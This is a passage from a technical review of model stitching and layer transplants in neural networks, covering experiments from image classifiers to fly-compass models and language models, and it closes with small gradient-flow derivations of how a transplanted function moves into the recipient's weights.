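For a case with two classes, suppose that the donor represents red as (1, 0) and green as (0, 1), and that the recipient reads (3, 1) as a zero and (−1, 2) as a one. Then

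$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns every red patch into a zero and every green patch into a one. Exchanging the two columns turns red into a one instead. The calculation makes no use of what the clusters mean, and only their separation matters. Smith and colleagues confirmed the role of separation by increasing the noise around each centre, which made the stitching accuracy fall.

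This also explains why the random donor used by Bansal and colleagues did not expose the problem. The deep layers of an untrained network don't sort pictures into clusters by class, so a linear map has no such clusters to relabel. The control rules out a map that learns the task from scratch, but it cannot rule out one that sends each cluster the donor formed independently to a region the recipient already labels.

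The risk should be greatest for behaviours with few possible outcomes, because the map then has few clusters to place. For example, a hypothetical donor language model might have early layers that separate German prompts from English ones, and every harmful request in the data used to train the map might happen to be in German. The map could then send German prompts to activations that already lead the recipient to refuse, and the stitched model would refuse all the harmful requests in a test set built the same way. An experimenter could easily conclude that the donor's layers detect harm, when they only separate German from English. Linear maps fitted around a transplanted transformer layer allow the same mistake.

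The colour and noise experiments establish that a good stitch can't serve as evidence that two networks share content, because it can occur when they share none. They don't prove that ordinary networks differ inside. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may well share most of their features, as Bansal and colleagues believe. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that their cleanest tests depart from the original method, because they trained the map on a task that the recipient had never learned.

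These results also weaken Bansal and colleagues' argument that a donor has the better representation if it improves the recipient. The colour network improved the digit network, but at some layers the digit network also improved the colour network when it was the donor, and they can't each be better than the other. Even stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy. That case needed no translation between representations, so the connecting layer must have been adding some processing of its own.

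### Activations that the recipient has never produced

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested task-loss stitching on a case that should be easy. They joined each layer of a network to each of the same network's possible continuations, then checked which layer scored as most similar to a given layer. It should be the layer itself, because a map that changes nothing then reproduces the original network exactly. They repeated this for ten ResNet-18 networks (a common convolutional design) and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

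Maps trained on task loss identified the right layer in 63.75 percent of cases for ResNet-18 and in 24.17 percent for the transformers. Maps fitted by activation matching identified it every time. Some of the failures were probably near ties, since many distant layers scored almost as well as the right one. The high scores of distant layers are also a problem in themselves, because early layers of an image classifier generally respond to simple features and late ones to whole categories.

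Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the trained maps were feeding the late layers activations they would never normally receive. For each layer, they trained a detector to recognise the recipient's usual activations at that depth and ran it on the stitching layer's output. In most cases the detector could distinguish that output from the usual activations almost perfectly, even where the stitched network's accuracy was excellent. With activation matching, by contrast, the detector flagged the activations as abnormal only when accuracy was low.

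Even this small adaptation drifts readily. Every task-loss map started from the activation-matching solution, so a map that joined a layer to itself initially left the network unchanged. Thirty passes through the training data still moved some of these maps far enough for the detector to flag their output. Lenc and Vedaldi had found a milder form of this drift when they trained maps to compensate for vertically flipped pictures. From the third layer on, maps trained on task loss gave fewer classification errors than maps fitted to the activations, but reproduced those activations less closely.

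When activations in a transplanted network are unusual, the late layers may be reaching the right answer in a way that neither network did before. In that case, the connecting layer is partly responsible for the success.

Balogh and Jelasity still think task-loss stitching can show that two layers are not functionally similar, since a method this lenient should find a match if there is one. Smith and colleagues are more doubtful, because a poor score can also mean that training did not find a good map. In their own example, a donor trained on ImageNet pictures with misleading textures reached at most 49.2 percent in an ordinary ImageNet recipient, well below that recipient's 76.1 percent. They suspect that this donor was worse at its own task and so formed looser clusters. Failure could also reflect co-adaptation, in which layers trained together work well only with each other. A failed stitch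 is stronger evidence of dissimilarity if the experimenter started from the activation-matching solution, trained for long enough and tried several learning rates.

### Making the stitch harder to pass

Activation matching works well for finding a layer within its own network, but less well between networks. Balogh and Jelasity looked for the corresponding layer in a second ResNet-18 with a different random start. Using the stitched network's accuracy, they identified it in 66.4 percent of cases with activation matching and 35.3 percent with task loss. Using the size of the remaining activation mismatch, they identified it in 92.5 percent. For the vision transformers, activation matching identified the right layer in only 11.9 percent of cases by accuracy and 25.2 percent by mismatch, compared with about 8 percent for guessing among twelve layers.

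Matching at the join can also be too strict. Some differences in the activations there have no effect on anything the late layers do, and a map that spends its capacity on them may lose accuracy for no good reason. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, therefore introduced functional latent alignment, which compares the stitched network with the intact recipient at every layer from the join to the last one before the output. If $h_l(x)$ is the recipient's own activation at layer $l$ and $\hat h_l(x)$ is the stitched network's, training minimises the average over inputs of

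$$\sum_{l} w_l\,\frac{\|\hat h_l(x) - h_l(x)\|}{\|h_l(x)\|}$$

with weights $w_l$ that add up to one. A stitched network with a low value imitates the recipient's processing as well as its answers.

Athanasiadis and colleagues then tested these objectives on a donor that had learned a shortcut. They inserted a coloured pixel into each CIFAR-10 photograph, with a fixed colour for each class, and trained the donor on those pictures. The donor does little better than chance on ordinary photographs, so it clearly depends on the pixel. The recipient was a normal CIFAR-10 classifier. In the deep layers, the two networks scored as highly similar under every objective, including activation matching and functional latent alignment. Much as with the colour patches, the donor can identify the class from the pixel in the pictures used to train the map, and the class largely determines the recipient's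 activations. The map can therefore match well even if the two networks have learned nothing in common about how cats or ships look.

To fix this, they train the map on artificial pictures. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise and adjust it until the donor's activation at the join is almost the same as for $x$. The result, $x'$, contains whatever the donor detects in $x$ but need not contain anything else. They use the recipient's own response to $x'$ as the training target, and measure the stitched network on ordinary test images. If the donor detects only a coloured pixel in a picture of a cat, $x'$ need not contain a cat. The recipient then doesn't respond to $x'$ as it would to a cat, so the map never learns to connect the donor's code for the pixel with the recipient's code for cats.

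Athanasiadis and colleagues call this procedure invariance-aware stitching. When they applied it, the pixel donor's measured similarity quickly dropped to chance as they used more of its layers. Similarity fell less sharply for the other donors. The recipient stitched to itself kept the most, followed by a network with a different random start and then one that had learned its features without labels. The procedure needs a training objective that takes its target from the recipient. It can't be combined with ordinary task loss, because the labels stay the same whichever picture the donor sees, and the recipient's response to $x'$ never enters the training.

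In a second experiment, which bears directly on relearning, Athanasiadis and colleagues used a donor trained on ten ImageNet classes and the same CIFAR-10 recipient. Neither network had seen the coloured pixels, which the researchers added only to the pictures used to fit and test the map. They then swapped the pixel patterns between classes and measured how much worse the stitched network matched the recipient. Under ordinary stitching, the match became clearly worse for all the objectives, so the map had picked up the pixels from the adaptation data and not from either network. Invariance-aware stitching reduced the effect greatly, often to almost nothing.

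A low score on this demanding test needs careful interpretation. The artificial pictures start as noise, and a recipient may react oddly to them in ways that make no difference on real photographs, so two networks could look more different than they are in normal use. Athanasiadis and colleagues concede that there is no true measure of functional similarity to check against, and that no single objective worked best across all the designs they tried. Both they and Balogh and Jelasity experimented only on image classifiers, so it is still unclear how well any of these repairs would work on language models.

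Two checks that take less computation follow from the relabelling argument. The first is to refit the map with the labels permuted, as in the experiment where a 7 counted as an 8. If the permuted stitch does as well, the score with the correct labels is weak evidence of whether the two codes correspond. The second is to fit the map on some classes and test it on the rest. A general translation between the two codes should work on classes it was not fitted on, while a map that only places known clusters should not. The random donor of Bansal and colleagues is still worth running, because it shows how much of the score the map can reach without a trained donor.

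### Refitting thirty numbers in a model of the fly's compass

In *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, published in October 2026, Yad and Nabila measured transplants both before and after a very small adaptation. Fruit flies track which way they are facing with a ring-shaped circuit of neurons, in which a bump of activity moves round as the fly turns. Several groups have mapped this circuit synapse by synapse in different flies. Yad and Nabila built artificial networks with that wiring and trained them to remember a direction after its cue had disappeared. Training adjusted how strongly each neuron, or each type of neuron, affected the others, along with the weights for reading in the cue and reading out the remembered direction. It could not add or remove connections.

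They transplanted these trained values onto the wiring of another fly, neuron by neuron, and changed nothing else. The recipient was therefore only a wiring diagram, with no training of its own. The networks were wrong by 0.3 to 1.6 degrees on their own wiring. After the transplant, the median error for each pair of flies was between 82 and 92 degrees, close to the 90 degrees that guessing gives. The matching procedure did not cause these errors, because a network mapped onto its own wiring with the same procedure worked as before.

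The failure is weaker evidence of large differences between the flies than it may seem, because holding a direction with no input requires a very exact balance, and almost any change upsets it. Making all the weights 1 percent larger or smaller was enough to raise the error to between 10 and 28 degrees, even on a network's own wiring. Overall strength was not the only problem, however, because the best single rescaling of all the weights only reduced the transplants' median error from 87 to 83 degrees.

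Yad and Nabila then refitted the transplants by training one adjustment for each type of neuron, about thirty numbers in all, for 600 steps with everything else frozen. They used less precise but less fragile networks, which had been trained with random disturbances to the weights and activity. They also included different reconstructions of the same fly, made with another filter for weak connections or another program for detecting synapses. The errors in the table are medians.

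| What differs between the two wirings | Error before refitting | Error after refitting | Transplants below 30° after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of connections, same fly | 45° | 8° | 92% |
| Synapse detector, same fly | 83° | 61° | 33% |
| Different fly | 88° | 57° | 21% |

Before adaptation, a new synapse detector and a new fly both left the error close to chance. In their planned test on the fragile networks, Yad and Nabila found no sign that transplants failed worse when the wirings were further apart. They attribute this to nearly all the transplants failing completely. After they refitted the sturdier networks, the error rose clearly with the distance between the wirings, with a rank correlation of 0.67. This small adaptation revealed a difference that the immediate scores had not shown. However, they had not planned the refits and treat them as exploratory.

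The refitted scores also include any improvement that came from training the thirty numbers rather than from the donor's values. In separate runs, networks trained with the same level of disturbance had a median error of 11.7 degrees on their own wiring, slightly worse than the 8 degrees that the best refitted transplants reached. The refit may therefore have improved the networks' accuracy as well as repairing the transplant. It evidently wasn't enough to make every combination of wiring and donor values work, because most of the transplants between flies still had errors above 30 degrees after the same thirty numbers were trained for 600 steps. One could measure the donor's contribution in the successful cases by shuffling its other values among the neurons and refitting the same thirty numbers on the same wiring.

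## Freezing or retraining the transplanted layers

Yad and Nabila trained about thirty numbers after their transplants. In the 2014 ImageNet experiment, Yosinski and colleagues trained millions of weights and ran each transplant twice, once with the copied layers frozen and once with every layer free to change. For many of the transplants, the donor's layers helped in one version but not in the other.

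### The four treatments

Yosinski and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two groups of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs in each. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network, called a base network, on each group. They then copied the first $n$ layers of a base network, with $n$ from 1 to 7, gave the layers above them random weights, and trained the resulting network to classify the photographs in B.

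The copied layers came from either the network trained on the same task, B, or the one trained on the other task, A. They either stayed frozen or trained with the other layers. The table compares these four treatments with the base network for B.

| Source of the copied layers | Copied layers frozen | Copied layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Worse with 3 to 6 layers, especially 4 or 5 | About equal to the base network |
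| Other task | Slightly worse with 3 layers, clearly worse with 4 to 7 | Better by 1.6 points on average |

The base network classified 62.5 percent of the test pictures correctly. Each training run took 450,000 steps of 256 pictures, or roughly 180 passes through half of ImageNet. This took nine and a half days on one graphics processor. Because each run took so long, Yosinski and colleagues could train only a few networks for each depth. They repeated the experiment on four random splits of the classes and averaged the gains over several depths.

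### Why the same-task copy matters

If Yosinski and colleagues had tested only layers from the other task, they would have found that freezing four or five copied layers lowers accuracy. The natural conclusion would have been that features learned on A don't suit B.

The same-task copy shows that this conclusion would be largely wrong. Its transplanted layers learned from the same pictures that the new upper layers train on, so they can't be unsuited to the task. They also work with the original upper layers, since putting those back would restore the base network and its 62.5 percent. But when the network was cut in the middle, new upper layers trained from random weights didn't work as well as the originals.

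Yosinski and colleagues attribute this loss to co-adaptation between neurons on neighbouring layers. The new upper layers have to adapt to frozen lower layers, which seems to be harder than training both together. The loss disappeared when they also trained the copied layers. It was also small when the copy extended nearly to the top of the network, leaving only one or two layers to relearn, and absent when they copied only the first two layers.

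The control makes it possible to divide the loss from a frozen transplant into two parts. If $a_{\text{base}}$ is the base network's accuracy, and $a_{\text{same}}(n)$ and $a_{\text{other}}(n)$ are the accuracies with $n$ frozen layers from the same task and the other task, then

$$a_{\text{base}} - a_{\text{other}}(n) = \big[a_{\text{base}} - a_{\text{same}}(n)\big] + \big[a_{\text{same}}(n) - a_{\text{other}}(n)\big]$$

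The first bracket is the loss from breaking up co-adapted layers, and the second is the loss from features specific to the donor's task. Co-adaptation accounted for most of the loss when three to five layers were transplanted, and task-specific features accounted for most of it with six or seven. This division assumes that cutting a network at a given layer does equal harm whichever task the network learned. That is plausible here because the two halves of ImageNet are so alike, but riskier when the donor and recipient had very different training.

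Yosinski and colleagues also made the tasks less alike by putting man-made objects in one group and natural ones in the other. With seven frozen layers from the other task, accuracy fell by 25 points, compared with 8 for the random split. These layers were still better than random ones. Networks with one or two frozen layers of random weights did much worse than the base network, and those with three or more were close to guessing.

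### The gain that remains after training

When the layers copied from the other task were also allowed to train, the network did better than one trained on B from scratch. The gain averaged 1.6 points across all seven depths and 2.1 points when at least five layers were copied. The network's upper layers had started from random weights, and the gain remained after 450,000 further training steps.

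The networks with layers copied from A beat the same-task networks by 1.4 points on average, although the copied layers in both had already trained for 450,000 steps, so extra training time does not explain this gain. The remaining difference is that the layers from A had learned from another 645,000 pictures, and their training on B did not remove all the benefit.

The same transplant can therefore look harmful or helpful depending on which layers the experimenters trained before measuring. With seven layers transplanted from the other task, the network was about 8 points worse than the base network if those layers stayed frozen. If they were trained too, it was better by about 2 points, based on the average for five to seven layers. Both figures are effects of the transplant after adaptation, because the base network, the control, trained on the same pictures without the donor's weights.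 Freezing the layers tests how well new upper layers can use the donor's features as they are, while training them tests whether the donor's weights are a better starting point than random ones.

None of the four treatments gives an immediate effect, because the upper layers start untrained. We also can't tell from the experiment what the copied layers still do after training. A gain of 1.6 points could mean that features from A survived in those layers, or that training replaced those features with better ones that were easier to reach from that starting point.

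### How much depends on the donor's features

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) looked for this benefit in medical imaging, where researchers usually started from a network trained on ImageNet. Their main task was to detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one. With about 250,000 training pictures, a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) reached 96.7 percent from ImageNet weights and 96.4 percent from random ones. Several much smaller networks showed almost no difference.

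The starting weights affected how fast the networks learned, so Raghu and colleagues tested whether this effect required the donor's features. For each layer, they drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the donor's. These weights serve as a control, like a sham transplant, because they keep the scale of the donor's weights but nothing the donor learned about pictures. Networks that started this way learned considerably faster than those with ordinary random weights. Shuffling the donor's weights within each layer worked about equally well.

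The scale alone also accounted for some of the final accuracy when there was little training data. The table shows the AUC of ResNet-50 for different numbers of training images.

| Starting weights | 5,000 pictures | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random weights | 92.2 | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Random weights with the donor's scale | not reported | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
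| The donor's weights | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 pictures, the donor's weights added 1.5 points, and 1.1 of those points came from their scale alone. With 100,000 pictures, the gain almost disappeared. An experimenter who compared a transplant only with ordinary random weights would credit the donor's features with an improvement that came mostly from better-scaled weights.

The scale of the trained weights probably doesn't explain the gain that Yosinski and colleagues found. Their same-task networks also began with layers whose weights had a trained scale, but didn't improve on the base network. The same-task copy therefore controls for weight scale as well as training time.

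Raghu and colleagues then copied only some of the layers, starting from the bottom, and trained the whole network. Copying the lowest layer produced the largest single gain in training speed. That layer contains Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges at particular angles. The donor's filters helped, but filters generated from a formula worked as well, so the benefit did not depend on this particular donor.

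They also compared the filters before and after training. In a small network, training visibly overwrote some of the donor's Gabor filters. In ResNet-50, the transplanted filters barely changed, but neither did the lowest filters when they started as random numbers. The first layer of a large network may not need to change much during training. Weights that still resemble the donor's after training are therefore poor evidence that the network uses what the donor learned.

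Raghu and colleagues also looked for the co-adaptation loss but did not find it. They froze ImageNet layers up to a chosen depth and started the layers above from either ImageNet weights or random ones. The choice made little difference. This is a weaker test than the same-task copy, because the upper ImageNet layers had adapted to the lower ones for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes, and that adaptation may be of little use for diagnosing eye disease. Raghu and colleagues suspect that the upper layers change so much during training on medical images that they learn to work with the lower ones whichever weights they start from.

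### When a well-trained donor does harm

The trained transplants in the 2014 experiment all helped on average, but theory suggests that this isn't guaranteed. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network whose inputs have two parts, one holding a signal and the other only noise. For a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the signal is

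$$y(\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}_1) \ \text{ in the donor's task}, \qquad y(\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}_2) \ \text{ in the recipient's task}$$

The tasks share the vector $\mathbf{u}$, while $\mathbf{v}_1$ is specific to the first task and $\mathbf{v}_2$ to the second. The recipient starts with a fraction of the donor's filters and small random weights for the rest, and all of its filters are then trained.

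If $\mathbf{u}$ is strong, the inherited filters already respond to something useful, and the recipient does better with more inherited filters, more training data for the donor and less noise in that data. If $\mathbf{u}$ is very weak, a well-trained donor can do harm. Its filters have grown large by learning $\mathbf{v}_1$, which the new task doesn't contain, and these large weights amplify the noise in the recipient's training examples. The recipient still fits its training set almost perfectly by memorising noise, so the harm appears only on examples outside that set.

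Large inherited weights are harmful in this analysis, but the donor's scale helped in the experiments of Raghu and colleagues. The results are compatible because the theory compares large weights with very small random ones in a simple network, while real networks have normalisation layers and other features that limit the effect of scale. Both results are reasons to report a control for weight size alongside any transplant that is trained further.

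### Where training from a donor ends up

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) copied every layer except the task-specific output layer from an ImageNet donor, then trained the whole network. They compared pairs of these networks with pairs trained from random weights, on chest x-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick sketches of objects.

Two networks that started from the donor made similar mistakes and stayed close together. On photographs, the distance between their weights was 193, compared with 815 for two networks trained from random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues also mixed the weights of each pair, $\Theta$ and $\tilde\Theta$, in every proportion:

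$$\Theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta + \lambda\,\tilde\Theta, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Averaging the weights of two good networks usually gives a bad one. But when both networks had started from the donor, every mixture of their weights worked, and some did slightly better than either original. The networks had ended up in the same "basin", a region of weights where the error stays low. Two networks that began from identical random weights did not end up in a common basin, so a shared starting point can't be the whole explanation. Evidently the donor's training had brought the weights to a region that later training didn't leave.

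That explains how the donor can still have an effect after a long adaptation, but its functions may change during training. Neyshabur and colleagues compared activations on chest x-rays using centered kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two networks represent the same inputs from 0 to 1. In the first block of layers, two networks trained from the donor's weights scored 0.82 with each other and 0.46 with the donor. In the last block, their similarity to the donor was 0.05. Training had apparently changed both networks in similar ways.

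Neyshabur and colleagues also separated the donor's knowledge of shapes from its other benefits by cutting the new task's pictures into squares and shuffling them, which destroys large shapes but preserves the pixel values. As the squares got smaller, the donor's accuracy advantage shrank on photographs and clip art, as expected if reused features were responsible. It did not shrink on sketches, and the donor still sped up learning on all three kinds of picture. They attribute the remaining benefit to simple statistics of the pixel values. The results of Raghu and colleagues suggest that weight scale may also contribute.

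They also took donors from different moments of ImageNet training. The donor's own accuracy jumped after the 30th and 60th passes through the data, when the training steps became smaller, but donors from just before and just after a jump were about equally useful. A donor's own accuracy therefore doesn't fully predict how useful it is as a starting point. Resetting single layers of the trained networks to their starting weights did more harm in the higher layers, which gave a further clue to where the donor's features matter.

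### Do the earliest layers transfer best?

Yosinski and colleagues concluded that features become less general from the bottom of a network to the top. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, disputed part of this. They fine-tuned an ImageNet network on twelve sets of pictures and measured how far each layer's weights had to move. If $\theta_A$ are the donor's weights, $\theta_r$ random ones and $\theta_B$ the weights after fine-tuning, a layer's transferability is

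$$T = \frac{D(\theta_r, \theta_B)}{D(\theta_A, \theta_B)}$$

where $D$ is the average absolute difference between corresponding weights. A value of 10 means that the donor's weights started ten times closer to the final ones than random weights did.

By this measure, transferability rose over the first few layers and then fell towards the output on nearly every dataset. The first layer was never the most transferable. Chen and colleagues think it is sensitive to changes in basic patterns such as textures and image size. On a set of bird photographs, for example, fine-tuning made some of its filters pick out the bird more clearly.

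The two studies may not disagree, because they measured different things. Yosinski and colleagues measured accuracy with the first layers frozen, which tests whether those layers are good enough. Chen and colleagues measured how much the layers changed when they were free to, and a layer can change a great deal for only a small improvement. A small change can also mislead, since ResNet-50's random filters hardly changed and would look well suited to the task if judged by distance alone. Chen and colleagues show that their measure, averaged over all layers, predicts how much a donor reduces the error on a dataset. This supports using it to compare datasets, but the apparent disagreement is about individual layers. The accuracy experiment is better evidence of whether an early layer can be reused unchanged, at least for pictures as similar as those in two halves of ImageNet.

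### Evidence from transformers

No published experiment seems to repeat all four treatments on a transformer, but several test parts of the design. An early one, *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019), froze different numbers of layers in the language models BERT and RoBERTa during fine-tuning. When only the output layers were trained, the models reached 64 percent of their normal quality on average. Training about half of the layers nearly restored normal quality. These models kept their original upper layers, so the result shows the effect of freezing without any cut between co-adapted layers.

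Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, combined freezing with transplants. They worked with language models that learn by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. On French medical text, they trained one 22-layer model in this way throughout. They trained another to predict the next word for most of the time and then returned it to filling in hidden words. This detour raised the average score on eight medical tasks from 58.9 to 61.6. (The score is F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

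Freezing the lowest eight layers during the detour removed most of the benefit, leaving a score of 59.3, while freezing the next seven left 61.2. This suggests that the benefit depends on changes in the lowest layers. To test whether copying layers would transfer it, Touchent and de la Clergerie copied groups of layers from the detour model (the donor) into the other model (the recipient), then trained only a simple classifier on the activations. On one task, classifying clinical cases, the recipient scored 32.8 without copied layers and the donor scored 39.9. Copying the donor's lowest layers lowered the recipient's score to 31.9. Copying the middle layers raised it to 35.3, closing about a third of the gap, and copying the last seven lowered it to 32.4.

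The layers that had to change during training were therefore not the ones that carried the benefit into another model afterwards. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute this to co-adaptation, because the recipient's upper layers had trained with different lower layers. This is likely, but they did not test the equivalent of a same-task copy. They had trained a second ordinary model with a different random seed, and transplanting its lowest layers would have shown how much damage the cut causes when donor and recipient have learned in the same way. They also did not train the hybrids further, so it is unknown whether a short adaptation would have recovered the benefit.

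The choice of training also affects comparisons between intact models. With the simple classifier, the detour model led by 7.1 points on clinical cases. After both models were fine-tuned on the same task, its lead was 4.0 points (67.4 versus 63.4).

A transplant can also succeed when frozen but give no detectable advantage once everything trains, the reverse of the pattern in the 2014 experiment. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026) studies groups of language models that exchange information through a small trained interface. The experimenters moved an interface trained on one family of problems to another family and froze it, then trained a shared adapter and a temporary output module around it. Accuracy on the harder problems reached 66 to 69 percent, and cutting the interface reduced it to chance. They then let the interface train too, and compared it with one that started from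 random weights. The final scores differed by about 2 points in each of two comparisons, with the transplant ahead in one and behind in the other. They had set 10 points in advance as the threshold for a meaningful benefit. Both versions kept an adapter trained on the first family of problems, so the comparison isolates the interface and may understate the overall contribution of the earlier training.

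*Borrowed Geometry* (2026), another experiment with frozen layers, shows why a network trained from scratch is a useful control. The paper describes freezing six middle layers from a large Gemma language model and training a linear interface of 113,000 weights around them. On a test of recalling stored patterns, this network got about 5 percent of the bits wrong, while a small transformer trained from scratch got 44 percent wrong, not much better than guessing. Each figure is an average of only two runs. On some other tasks, the small transformer did as well as the frozen layers or better, so success on those tasks would have been weak evidence about the donor.

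### What freezing protects

In the 2014 experiment, freezing the copied layers also fixed what they computed, because they sat at the bottom of the network and their input was always the same images. For a frozen block in the middle of a transformer, *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) points out that trainable layers lower down can change the residual stream, and with it the block's input. The block's output then drifts even though its weights are still exactly the donor's. To preserve the block's function as well, an experimenter has to freeze everything that feeds into it or check its activations during training.

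Freezing more layers doesn't always preserve more of a network's abilities either. *Losing the name before the box* (2026) adapted object detectors of four designs to narrow tasks, training different numbers of layers, and measured how well they still found other objects. In two designs, training more layers did more damage, as expected, but in another it did less. These comparisons were not randomised, but they give some reason to doubt that a depth found safe in one architecture will be safe in another.

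Training the surrounding layers can also make a part less useful elsewhere. *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates* (2025) trained a vision encoder with a smaller stand-in for a large language model, then attached the encoder to the large model with no further training. Letting the stand-in's early layers train too improved its own scores on text and image tasks. But the encoder then lost much of its ability to work with the large model, because the stand-in's internal representations had drifted away from the large model's. Someone who tested only the stand-in would have concluded that the extra training helped.

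## How further training moves a function between donor and recipient weights

When the copied weights and the recipient's own weights train together, the function of the copied weights can move to the recipient's. Nobody can trace this weight by weight in a language model, but networks with two or three weights go through similar processes and are small enough to solve by hand.

### Two weights in a row

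Suppose that a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$ from the donor and then by a weight $a$ from the recipient:

$$f(x) = a\,w\,x$$

Right after the transplant, the product $aw$ is 3, so the network triples its input. In the adaptation data, the right output is $x$ itself, so training has to bring the product down to 1. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$. Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes the weights at the rates

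$$\frac{da}{dt} = -(aw-1)\,w, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = -(aw-1)\,a$$

Each weight moves in proportion to the other one. Multiplying the first equation by $2a$ and the second by $2w$ gives the same right-hand side, $-2(aw-1)aw$. So $a^2$ and $w^2$ fall at the same speed, and

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(a^2 - w^2) = 0$$

This constant difference determines where training ends. If $a=1$ and $w=3$ at the start, the difference $a^2 - w^2$ is $-8$. At the end $w = 1/a$, so $a^2 - 1/a^2 = -8$, which gives $a^2 = \sqrt{17}-4 \approx 0.123$. Swapping the starting values of $a$ and $w$ swaps their final values.

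| Start | End | Loss of the transplanted weight | Output for $x=1$ if the donor's original $w$ is put back |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ w=3$ | $a=0.35,\ w=2.85$ | 5% | 1.05 |
| $a=3,\ w=1$ | $a=2.85,\ w=0.35$ | 65% | 2.85 |

Training barely changes the transplant in the first run and overwrites most of it in the second. Yet the two networks give identical outputs at every moment of training, because the product $p = aw$ changes at the rate $-(p-1)\sqrt{64+4p^2}$ in both runs.

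Further training overwrites the transplanted weight because the large recipient weight next to it gives it a large gradient. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena*, a 2025 position paper, describes the extreme case, in which the one of two layers with larger weights receives almost no gradient and only the other layer trains.

The experimenter can shift this balance with the learning rates. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, solved a more general version of the model in which each layer has its own learning rate, $\eta_a$ or $\eta_w$. The constant quantity is then

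$$\eta_w a^2 - \eta_a w^2$$

Freezing the transplant ($\eta_w = 0$) holds $w$ at 3 and forces $a$ down to $1/3$. If the transplant learns ten times as fast as the recipient, the first run ends at about $a=0.61$ and $w=1.64$, so the transplant loses 45 percent of its value instead of 5 percent.

### A transplant that responds to the wrong feature

When a weight is a single number, training can only make it larger or smaller. Kunin and colleagues also let $w$ be a list of numbers, whose direction determines which feature of the input the network responds to. In this case, the time of measurement matters a great deal.

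Suppose that the transplanted vector $w$ has length 3 and points 60 degrees away from the direction the new task needs, while $a$ is 1 and the ideal product has length 1. The equations then predict two phases of training. At a learning rate of 0.001, $a$ shrinks within about 500 steps until the output is as good as the donor's direction allows, which removes roughly nine-tenths of the error. The transplant then turns slowly towards the needed direction, coming within 26 degrees of it after roughly 10,000 steps. An experimenter who stopped when the loss flattened would therefore find the donor's feature intact, but one who trained twenty times longer would find it largely replaced.

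If $a$ is 3 and $w$ has length 1, the transplant turns just as far within a few hundred steps.

### Why distance in weights is a poor measure

In the first run of the two-weight model, the transplanted weight kept 95 percent of its value, but the network no longer tripled its input. Conversely, tripling $a$ and dividing $w$ by three reduces the transplanted weight by two-thirds but leaves the function unchanged. So the distance a transplanted weight moves doesn't show whether the donor's behaviour survived.

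Larger networks have more of this freedom. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with dissimilar internal activations, or different functions with similar activations. The freedom shrinks if the networks must also withstand small random changes to their weights. In *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018), the weights of networks with different random starting points moved further apart during training, while their outputs changed in much the same way for most of it.

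Experiments that reset one layer of a trained network to its starting weights give more direct evidence. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) reports that resetting the first layer of a small digit classifier badly hurt its performance, while resetting any one of the later layers had little effect. The distance a layer's weights had moved during training did not obviously predict the damage. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) reports that another measure of distance also failed to predict it.

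The two-weight model suggests why. Resetting $w$ changes the output by $a$ times the distance $w$ moved, so the effect depends on how strongly the rest of the network amplifies the change. In a large network, the effect also depends on whether later layers use what changed.

### When the recipient has its own route

To absorb a function, the recipient needs some other way to compute it. The simplest such network adds a recipient weight $b$ that bypasses the transplant:

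$$f(x) = (a\,w + b)\,x$$

The right output is again $x$, and the network starts at $a = w = 1$ and $b = 0$. The transplanted route already produces this output, so the error is zero and gradient descent alone would not change the weights.

Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In this model, this adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(a^2+w^2+b^2)$ to the loss, with a small $\lambda$. At first the decay shrinks $a$ and $w$, and the output falls slightly below 1. The gradient then raises all three weights, including $b$, to correct this. Decay subtracts less from $b$ than from $a$ and $w$ because $b$ is small. As these steps repeat, more of the function gradually moves into $b$.

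The end point follows from the size of the weights. Let $p = aw$ be the part of the output that passes through the transplant. The two weights start equal and remain equal, so $a^2+w^2 = 2p$. With the output held near 1, $b$ is close to $1-p$, and the sum of squares is

$$2p + (1-p)^2 = 1 + p^2$$

It falls from 2 to 1 as $p$ goes from 1 to 0. Decay therefore moves the whole function into the recipient's weight. When $\lambda$ is small, the transplant's share after $n$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ satisfies approximately

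$$\frac{1}{p} - 1 - 2\ln p = 2\,\eta\lambda n$$

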